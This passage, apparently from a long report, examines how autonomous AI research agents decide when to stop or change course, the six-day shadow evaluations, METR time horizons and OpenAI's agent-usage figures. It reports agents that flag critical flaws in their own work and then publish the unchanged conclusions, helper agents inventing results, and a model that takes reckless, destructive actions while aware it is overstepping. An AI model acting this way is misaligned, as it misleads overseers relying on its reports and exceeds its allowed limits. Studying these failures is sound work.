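- **Whether the question should change.** The model turns out to calculate correctly but to write its answers in a form the test rejects, so more work on the training text would miss the problem.
- **Whether the remaining budget would do more elsewhere.** The filter may deserve another test, but a likelier cause should come first.

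An autonomous researcher has to decide for itself when to stop, change course or start again, usually on incomplete evidence, while a research intern can leave those decisions to the person who wrote the request.

### When another experiment is worth running

The basic rule is to continue as long as the expected gain from the next step exceeds its cost. For an experiment, the expected gain is roughly:

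**expected gain = chance the approach works × chance the experiment detects it × value of a success**

Suppose a fix for the arithmetic would be worth 200 training runs to the company, and the researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the number pages will provide it. An experiment with 32 runs would detect the improvement 80% of the time if it is real. The expected gain is 0.30 × 0.80 × 200, or 48 runs, which is more than the 32 the experiment uses, so the experiment is worth doing.

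A null result should lower the 30%, but by how much depends on the experiment's power. Let's say luck produces a significant improvement 2.5% of the time when the approach doesn't work. After a null result, the chance that it works is:

**(0.30 × chance of missing a real effect) ÷ (0.30 × chance of missing a real effect + 0.70 × 0.975)**

A small experiment with 23% power misses a real effect 77% of the time, so the result is 0.231 ÷ 0.9135, or about 25%. With 80% power it is 0.06 ÷ 0.7425, or about 8%. The expected gain from a new 32-run experiment changes accordingly:

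| Evidence so far | Chance the approach works | Expected gain from 32 more runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 48 runs |
| Null result, 23% power | 25% | 40 runs |
| Null result, 80% power | 8% | 13 runs |

If the weak test finds nothing, a proper experiment is still worth running, but if the strong test finds nothing, the researcher should stop. It would take about seven null results in a row from the weak test to justify as much doubt as one from the strong test.

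The company should also consider what else it could do with the runs. If another possible cause has a 50% chance of being correct and needs the same kind of experiment, testing it has an expected gain of 80 runs. The company should test that cause first, even though the filter idea has not been ruled out.

In practice, the 30% and the 200 runs are guesses. The rule also covers only the next step and leaves out what a researcher might learn about other causes from a failed experiment. Even so, the calculation shows why a researcher should rarely drop a promising idea after one small test.

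### Two unpublished papers

Most benchmarks don't test these decisions well, because they fix the question and the measure in advance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left much more to the agent in two shadow evaluations based on unpublished papers. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the authors who graded the results had already spent months on the same questions.

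Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference:

- **Personas.** Can researchers break a chatbot's personality down into separate traits, and control them by changing the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts)?
- **TabPFN.** This is a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when new data make the model much less accurate, and stays silent when the data change harmlessly, for example through a change of scale. The alarm has to work without knowing the right answers.

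The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, separate credit for GPUs, and access to the web. It could start helper agents and check its spending and remaining time at any point. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form.

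People intervened three times. They fixed an OpenClaw bug that crashed sessions. They extended the deadline from five days to six after the agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject". Finally, they asked for more readable versions because the drafts were almost impossible to follow.

The authors then graded the papers as they would grade conference submissions:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
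|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, objected that the agent had apparently hand-picked its five main traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose". It had also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, so a model could score well by copying vocabulary without any deeper change in personality.

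### Giving up on ideas too soon

Kirgis and colleagues studied the agents' logs and identified five failure modes. The agents had poor judgment about what makes research publishable, responded uncreatively to flaws in their research designs, and didn't backtrack effectively from dead ends. They also managed time and money poorly and drifted from their instructions.

In earlier trial runs, agents had settled on an approach too quickly. The team therefore told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, although a helper agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tested the first, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours, without pursuing the other two.

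The paper's original headline claim was that traits would carry over to behavior that hadn't been trained. An early test gave a null result, so the agent dropped the claim and used much more computing time to show that the negative finding held for other models. A later comparison with a rival method, given the same training budget, overturned the paper's new headline claim as well.

The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never changed course again. It wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could make good use of the model's internal workings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

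The formula for updating after a null result shows how large such a leap can be. Suppose each of the six approaches had an independent 30% chance of working, and the agent tested each with 23% power. After six null results, there would still be an 83% chance that at least one approach works. With 80% power, the chance would be about 40%. Nobody has calculated the power of the agent's actual tests, but Kirgis and colleagues describe them as underpowered and based on small or artificial datasets.

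Both agents made this worse by testing their most ambitious ideas first. They habitually rejected ideas on weak evidence, so they discarded the most interesting ones first. Africa observed that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

### Finding a flaw and keeping the conclusion

The agents had plenty of warning that their papers weren't good enough. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It also found many of the faults that the human graders later found. It wrote of the TabPFN paper that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's objection.

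The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They made local repairs, such as rerunning an experiment or adding a check, but neither abandoned its approach and started again. They could have given the question to a new helper agent that had no information about the failed attempts, but they rarely did, although they routinely used such helpers for other work.

Part of the problem was that the agents prioritized poorly. The reviews listed the fatal flaws alongside many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which recommended accepting early drafts.

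Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if models can recognize weak research better than they can produce strong research, developers could use the models' reviews as a training signal. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger study. It gave 100 research tasks from seven scientific fields to eight combinations of model and scaffold, one of which used Claude Opus 4.8. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a critical problem in its own review and then reported the conclusion unchanged. On a task about predicting the load on heating and cooling systems, for example, an agent found that its baseline was broken. Fixing it would have taken one line of code, but the agent left it broken and opened its abstract with the resulting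 false claim.

The agents had more trouble acting on flaws than changing their plans, at least by Fei and colleagues' count. They reported a conclusion despite a known flaw in 660 cases, while stopping early, sticking with a failed approach and endlessly polishing one solution together accounted for roughly 390 failures. A language model did most of the labeling, and although it agreed well with human experts overall, Fei and colleagues consider the labels in this group less certain than the rest.

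These results also make it less likely that the agents in the shadow evaluations were just unlucky with their questions. Agents can write, in the same run, a sound criticism and a report that contradicts it, and nothing forces them to reconcile the two.

### Time and money left over

The agents gave up early even though they weren't running out of resources. The Personas agent used just over a third of its credit for model calls, and the TabPFN agent finished with 59% unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both had checked their budgets frequently, so a lack of information doesn't explain why they stopped.

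GPT-5.5 had a similar problem in PostTrainBench's ten-hour runs. Each time it stopped early, someone had to tell it to continue, according to a leaderboard note cited by Kirgis and colleagues. They suspect that agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour. Agents learn largely from human writing, but an agent can read and revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

Agents can also waste money by checking too often on something they are waiting for. In an earlier experiment by much of the same team, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues reported in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that the project cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and most of the rest went on repeatedly checking the app's status.

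Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN evaluation with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. They added a loop that restarted the agent with a new review of its paper whenever it stopped with budget left. This agent made the opposite mistake, using up its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours still available.

The agent had spent most of that time testing hypotheses, and began to scale up a candidate solution only after using most of its credit. That left a few hundred dollars for writing the paper, enough for only a couple of drafts. The team judged that the experiments were again underpowered and that the paper made no new contribution. However, the agent did find and use a dataset with a real shift in the data, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

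An agent can also misjudge where to spend its effort. One of the agents that Fei and colleagues studied had to work out the physical parameters behind six sets of data, and was scored on its average across all six. It was doing well on four, but one score of −12.1 lowered the average. The agent correctly identified this as the main problem, made one focused attempt to fix it and concluded that it lacked the data to go further. It then spent its remaining budget raising a good score from 0.38 to 0.79.

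This added only 0.07 to the average. Raising the worst score from −12.1 to −11.6 would have added more. The agent's choice was reasonable if the worst score couldn't improve, but one failed attempt is weak evidence for that.

### Knowing how much work remains

To divide a budget sensibly, an agent has to estimate how much the rest of the job will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four kinds of task: solving box-pushing puzzles, searching for information, fixing software and managing a warehouse. They recorded each attempt, then replayed it to the same model one step at a time. After each step, the model had to give a range for how much more the task would take or declare it impossible.

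All five models were more likely to underestimate than overestimate the resources they still needed. In attempts that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually recognized failure only in the last fifth of the attempt. Models that completed more tasks weren't much better at these estimates, so this skill may not improve automatically as agents get better at research.

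These agents gave up too late, whereas the Personas and TabPFN agents dropped ideas too early. The TabPFN agent made both errors in the same project. After rejecting six approaches in 14 hours, it held on to its conclusion for too long, spending days revising a paper that its own reviewer kept rejecting.

Telling an agent its budget doesn't necessarily help it decide when to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes tests in which small models kept consulting a source that never gave them useful information. When told they had eight actions, the agents tended to answer at the eighth, and when told they had 16, they waited until the sixteenth. The larger budget roughly doubled their use of the failing source without making them succeed more often. They treated the budget as a deadline instead of weighing what the next action might gain.

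### What the agents did well

The failures are more striking because the engineering went so well. In the shadow evaluations, the agents ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of GPU hours and dealt with almost every technical problem themselves. For example, when four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent found that a system folder was missing and fixed the problem.

This surprised most of the twelve coauthors whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed before the experiments. The coauthors knew the plan, and nine of the eleven who answered this question had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The coauthors predicted the outcome more accurately, with a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept.

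The graders liked the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled the authors' own early ideas, were reasonable. The Personas agent also produced a minor finding that Africa considered significant. Training a model on harmful responses can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, but the agent found that training only on the style of such responses did not have this effect.

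The team found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their initial, more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft. When a replication briefly seemed to reverse the TabPFN paper's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. In the clearest safety lapse, one agent saved an access token (a kind of password) in its project files.

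So the agents were honest about their results but not good at deciding what to do next. An agent could report every failed test accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. An honest agent that makes this mistake is easier to supervise than a dishonest one, because a person who reads the results can see where the project went wrong.

The agents followed their instructions less reliably as the work went on. Early on, they acknowledged the rules about exploration time, but they later ignored them. Only one of them used its paid credit for the strongest reviewing tool. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and the conference could have rejected them without review for that alone.

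### How much two papers can show

The study's most obvious weakness is its size. The team had only two main runs, a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, and two trial runs that used Claude Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning. The same failures appeared in all five runs, so they are unlikely to be accidents. But two questions are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research in general, and the agents might have done better on a less ambitious question.

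The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. That may have made them harsher. But the agents' own reviewer, which saw only the papers, raised many of the same objections and usually rated them "Weak Reject". Blind human reviewers might therefore have been more lenient than the graders, but they probably still would not have accepted the papers.

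The agents also couldn't decline to write a paper, because their instructions required one. A human researcher with no good result after six days could say so and keep working. The requirement may help explain why the TabPFN agent turned its failed attempts into a negative finding, but it doesn't explain why the agents left so much of their budgets unused.

Faults in OpenClaw are another possible explanation. After each crash, the team's repair reset the session, and the agent lost some of its memory of the work. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, yet both papers had the same kinds of problem. The repeat in Codex also makes it less likely that OpenClaw was the main cause.

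A better scaffold might still help. In a *Nature* news story carried by the Chinese site 虎嗅网, *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), one expert argued that stricter controls would fix some of the failures. A reader of the team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, commented that managing a budget, calling in reviewers and deciding when work is good enough may depend as much on the scaffold as on the model.

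Kirgis and colleagues tried to improve their scaffold by asking Claude Fable 5 to read the logs of the trial runs and revise it, with limited success. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the research agents had drawn broad conclusions from small tests.

The team's views may have influenced the study too. Its core members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into a runaway superintelligence, and they chose the papers, designed the scaffold and interpreted the logs. They disclosed this and recruited coauthors with other views. Those coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment, or got locked into a belief. The team released the reviews and survey answers but withheld the detailed logs for the paper that was not yet public, so outsiders can check only part of the interpretation.

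Finally, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both have successors. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but do not appear to have published results by early December 2026. Evidence from other tests is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over human experts on TasteVal suggests that newer models are better at choosing the next experiment once they have a problem to work on.

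But newer agents still seldom backtracked in the tests by Lee and colleagues, and relied on their first attempts in Hong's. Newer models may no longer have some of the failures seen in the shadow evaluations, but they probably still seldom start again.

### Putting the decision in the scaffold

A scaffold can make some stopping decisions for the model, so developers don't have to wait for models to improve. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a research system whose instructions change the agent's strategy as it runs out of experiments. With more than 20 left, the agent explores freely. It then concentrates on promising directions, and with fewer than five left it proposes only experiments with strong evidence behind them. When none are left, it has to stop and summarize its findings.

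This schedule might have prevented GPT-5.6 Sol from using most of its credit before it scaled up a solution. But the schedule depends on how many experiments remain, not on what the earlier ones found, so an agent that had rejected its best idea after a weak test would still spend the rest of its budget on worse ones.

Scaffolds can also use the model's own estimates. Lin and colleagues calculated that having the software end an attempt as soon as the model called the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) in failed attempts, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped attempts would have succeeded.

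Whether early stopping is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at $30 each and half of them fail. If early stopping saves half the cost of the failures but also ends three attempts that would have succeeded, the company saves $750, or $250 for each success lost. That makes sense for routine jobs worth less than $250 each, but much less sense for ambitious research, where most attempts fail and one success can pay for all the other attempts.

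Training can improve the estimates. Lin and colleagues trained a small model on worked examples from the box-pushing puzzles, and its accuracy at predicting whether an attempt would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the remaining cost was harder, and even after further training, the range the model predicted contained the true cost only 47% of the time. Models trained on one kind of task also lost most of their gains when tested on another, so training on puzzles may do little to improve estimates in research.

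Developers could instead train agents on research itself and require them to manage a budget. In *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that improve AI systems, every action that uses resources reduces a fixed budget. The agent sees how much of the budget each action uses and has to decide how much to use for producing data, training models and testing them. Researchers can then increase the budget and see whether the agent uses the extra resources well.

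A scaffold could also deal with the most common failure that Fei and colleagues found. If an agent writes that its result is unreliable, the software can reject the report until the agent changes the result or the claim. Fei and colleagues did not test this, and an agent could satisfy the rule by adding a caveat, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did. The software also cannot detect that the agent has overlooked a better explanation if that explanation appears nowhere in the agent's files.

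## Working longer without human help

The Personas and TabPFN agents each worked for six days with little human help, and neither produced an acceptable paper. Running time is therefore a poor measure of independence. A more useful measure is how big a job an agent can finish properly before a person has to step in. METR estimates this using tasks that people have also been timed on, while OpenAI looks at the jobs its own researchers give to agents, and the two methods produce very different results.

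### Tasks, timings and a curve

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and estimated a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

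1. **Choose the tasks.** METR uses more than a hundred, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can score.
2. **Time people on them.** Paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
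3. **Run the agent.** The agent makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious attempts for reward hacking.
4. **Fit a curve.** The curve gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which it crosses 50%.

A simplified version of the curve is:

**P = 1 ÷ (1 + t ÷ h)**

Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. METR fits a separate curve to each agent's results, and some fall more steeply than this one. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the simplified curve gives these values:

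| Task length for a skilled person | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours (three working days) | 40% |
| 64 hours (eight working days) | 20% |

The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks only a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. For it to succeed 99% of the time, the task would have to take a person less than ten minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore of little use to a company that lacks the resources to check an agent's work.

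The horizon also doesn't measure how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Doing many small jobs in a row doesn't lengthen an agent's horizon either. METR counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

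### The latest estimates

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast had been much too conservative (Cotra, 2026).

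But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and Opus 4.6 solved nearly every task in the suite. The suite also has few very long tasks, and METR more often has to guess how long those would take a person. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

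The human timings add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons without treating those timings as exact. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the timings are all too high or all too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon shifts by a factor of 2.3, so the 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 could be about 5 hours or about 28.

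The same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecast that only counts doublings doesn't account for this difference.

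METR warns against reading the horizon as a measure of office work. It times people who have no background in the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code might be much faster. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

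*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's newest assessment, warns that the abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

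### How errors compound

One explanation for why long tasks are hard is that they offer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, such as editing a file or starting a run, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the result and the agent never corrects one, the chance of success is:

**0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37**

At 1,000 steps it is about one in 23,000. The arithmetic is much kinder to an agent that notices its mistakes and repairs them. If it repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 90%:

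| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold cut in unrepaired mistakes lets the agent complete jobs about ten times as long, even if it gets no better at the individual steps. This fits the findings of Kwa and colleagues, who looked for the causes of longer horizons and found that models had become more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, as well as better at reasoning and using tools.

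In research, the share of mistakes an agent can repair depends on the kind of mistake. An agent immediately notices a crash, but a silent bug can make the result worthless even if every later step is perfect. If half of an agent's mistakes are silent, it can't get past the second row of the table, however good it is at fixing crashes. An agent must also act on the mistakes it notices. Fei and colleagues found that agents identified critical flaws in their own work and reported the conclusions anyway.

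Compounding also doesn't explain all the failures. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts would all have gone the same way on only about 3% of tasks. Many of the failures therefore probably came from something the agent couldn't do, rather than a slip that another attempt might have avoided.

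### What OpenAI measured

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its intern goal and gave figures on how its researchers use agents. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that the 3.1 figure means 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. This total includes helper agents and agents running side by side. Four agents that run for six hours each add up to three agent-workdays, even if three of them fail. Fortune (2026) presented the 3.1 as one detail of how AI is speeding up OpenAI's research, but the figure measures the agents' total running time, not what they achieved.

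The median researcher's use of coding agents has also grown, from a modest level at the start of the year to more than $600 worth a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. At the 90th percentile, it was more than $7,000 a day. Averaged over everyone in the organization, the top tenth's use alone comes to more than $700 a day per person, so the 3.1 workdays probably reflect a group of very heavy users more than the typical researcher.

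Other figures come closer to showing what the agents accomplish:

- **Success.** OpenAI had an agent classify past sessions by outcome and by how long the task would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several task lengths.
- **Interventions.** Over the last six months of the data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.
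- **Technical support.** Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for help. Fewer people came to several teams' troubleshooting sessions, and one team stopped holding them.
- **Experiments.** The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.
- **Kinds of work.** In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they did more of everything, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output.

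The support figures are among the more persuasive evidence, because a researcher who gets a bad answer from an agent can still ask a colleague. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the missing requests went instead. But better infrastructure could also have reduced the need for help, and the company describes the reports about troubleshooting sessions as anecdotal.

The share of planning is harder to interpret because OpenAI counted tokens. A decision to drop a project may take one paragraph, while the project's code takes thousands of lines. A small share of the text could therefore have a large influence on the research, as a small share of the hours did for the people Owen interviewed, but OpenAI reports that people still set the priorities.

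Even if agents had succeeded at every task of four to eight hours, they would have completed fewer than half without help, because more than half of their successes involved human intervention. If only successes without help count, a rough estimate puts their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work below eight hours. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, since a person can redirect an agent that would have succeeded anyway.

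The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also reported November's figure of 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks. That figure would put the 50% horizon at around two or three hours.

### Has OpenAI shown that it has an intern?

OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and gives several reasons for caution. It counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as "researchers." The usage figures cover most, but not all, of the agents' work. The amount of code is easy to count but has an uncertain relationship to progress, and the growth in experiments came when the company also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures.

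The success rates have further weaknesses. The task lengths are a model's estimates, whereas METR times people doing its tasks. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many of the more open-ended tasks. Researchers also choose what to delegate. They may hand over harder work as agents improve, which would make the success rate understate the improvement. They may also avoid tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make it overstate what agents can do across the whole job.

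Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published its own assessment. It also pointed out that most of the evidence concerns spending and volume. Both criticisms are fair, although OpenAI has published more about its agents' failures than it would need to if it only wanted a favorable assessment.

Agents clearly carry out well-defined tasks, and the interventions show that humans direct them. The evidence is weakest for the part of the definition that says "a few days." The longest tasks that OpenAI discusses individually take four to eight hours, and it gives no success rate for tasks of several days. A few successes would satisfy the definition, so OpenAI has probably met it as written, but it hasn't shown that a researcher can hand over a three-day task and expect to get it back finished.

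### Why the two measures disagree

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks and the forecasts that extend them greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam compared agents' time horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time. Naam estimated recent models' horizons on METR's scale from their scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. These estimates were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

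The estimate for the best model available on September 1 was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's own tasks.

Part of the gap may come from the estimate itself, which uses a different index to extend METR's scale well past 16 hours, the point up to which METR trusts its own measurements. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the gap is large than of its exact size.

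An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam takes up. Suppose 15% of the jobs that researchers delegate are impossible, perhaps because the data they need doesn't exist. To succeed on 80% of all jobs, the agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones. On the simplified curve, an agent with a 16-hour horizon reaches 94% only on tasks of up to one hour, so its 80% horizon falls from four hours to one. If 20% of the jobs are impossible, its 80% horizon is zero.

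Some research tasks are impossible. An intern can return one to the person who requested it, but an autonomous researcher has to recognize without help that the task is impossible. The agents that Lin and colleagues tested usually recognized this only near the end of an attempt.

### Mythos and projects that take weeks

METR has also given agents larger research problems, which need ideas as well as code. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, METR tested an early version on an unpublished machine learning task. According to a summary page titled *METR*, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and implement those insights.

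This is better evidence of work lasting days than OpenAI's statement, though it comes from one task and another company's model. The model was weak in the parts of the job that an autonomous researcher can't leave to anyone else. It judged the quality of its ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

Its successor, Mythos 5, is more capable, but Anthropic judged that it still couldn't substitute for the company's engineers. Anthropic collected examples of the model falling short of human researchers, and the most common failure was stating a guess as fact without checking it.

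Unchecked guesses do more damage as projects get longer. Suppose an agent makes one each working day, and each has a 10% chance of spoiling the result. The project is 90% likely to be sound after one day, but only 12% likely after four weeks (20 working days). A person who reads the work every Friday could catch many of these errors while they affect only a few days of work.

Working alone for longer also gives a model more opportunities to do harm. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Anthropic's analyses of the model's internal workings indicate that it is aware it is overstepping as it acts.

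### A longer horizon or different skills?

If an autonomous researcher is an intern that can work longer without help, progress on ordinary tasks should eventually produce one. Pachocki thinks long tasks and vague tasks are hard for much the same reason, which supports this idea. An agent that can reliably direct its own work through a month-long project may already have learned much of what people call research judgment.

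METR has found similar exponential trends in fields beyond software, although the horizons differ greatly. So judgment could be behind coding but improving just as fast. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. If the horizon for open-ended research were 100 times shorter than the one for coding, and both doubled at that rate, research would reach coding's present level in a little over two years. Cotra's account suggests a slower trend from 2019 through 2025, a little less than two doublings a year. At that rate, it would take closer to four years.

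The case for different skills begins with tasks on which agents don't improve by working longer. In a July 2026 proposal, METR (2026) measured this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than the person only when the budget is smaller than that. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, it estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500.

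METR then ran six agents, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but after more than $10,000 of spending, the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. Spending $3,000 on a person's work buys only about a 1.2% speedup.

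Even if an agent can beat a person at a budget of $1,000, running it twice won't double the gain. METR explains this by comparing the work to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement quickly picks the low apples, but more time doesn't help it reach the rest. A person starts more slowly but can keep finding new kinds of improvement. Vague goals can't explain the agents' limit on NanoGPT, which has a clear score and short experiments.

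Yet the limit rose between model generations, from nothing to a few thousand dollars, as one would expect if the range of ideas grows along with other abilities. The experiment is therefore evidence against the belief that an intern becomes a researcher simply by running longer, but much weaker evidence against the belief that better models will do both jobs.

The evaluations that METR's staff rejected are stronger evidence for a separate skill, because designing a useful test requires deciding what is worth measuring. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist whose team ran the six-day trials, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Epoch AI's tests of real work support the same conclusion, because Hong found that even the top two models on Epoch's general index fell short of its employee standard.

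Neither result rules out that judgment is improving but lags behind coding. As long as no design is useful, the count of useful designs stays at zero, even if models are getting steadily closer to producing one. Anyone who extends the coding horizon to predict an autonomous researcher therefore has to guess the length of the lag, and METR's result is consistent with either two years or ten.

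## The thresholds companies and forecasters have set

Several companies have written capability thresholds into their safety frameworks because they can't tell from a chart of time horizons when their agents will move beyond intern-level work. Each threshold marks in advance a level of ability that calls for further safeguards. Some thresholds for AI research concern how much a model helps researchers or whether it could replace them, while others concern how fast the company's AI is improving.

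These measures can give conflicting results. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for speed, one day after saying that its newest model did not seem close to replacing its research staff (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

### What the companies measure

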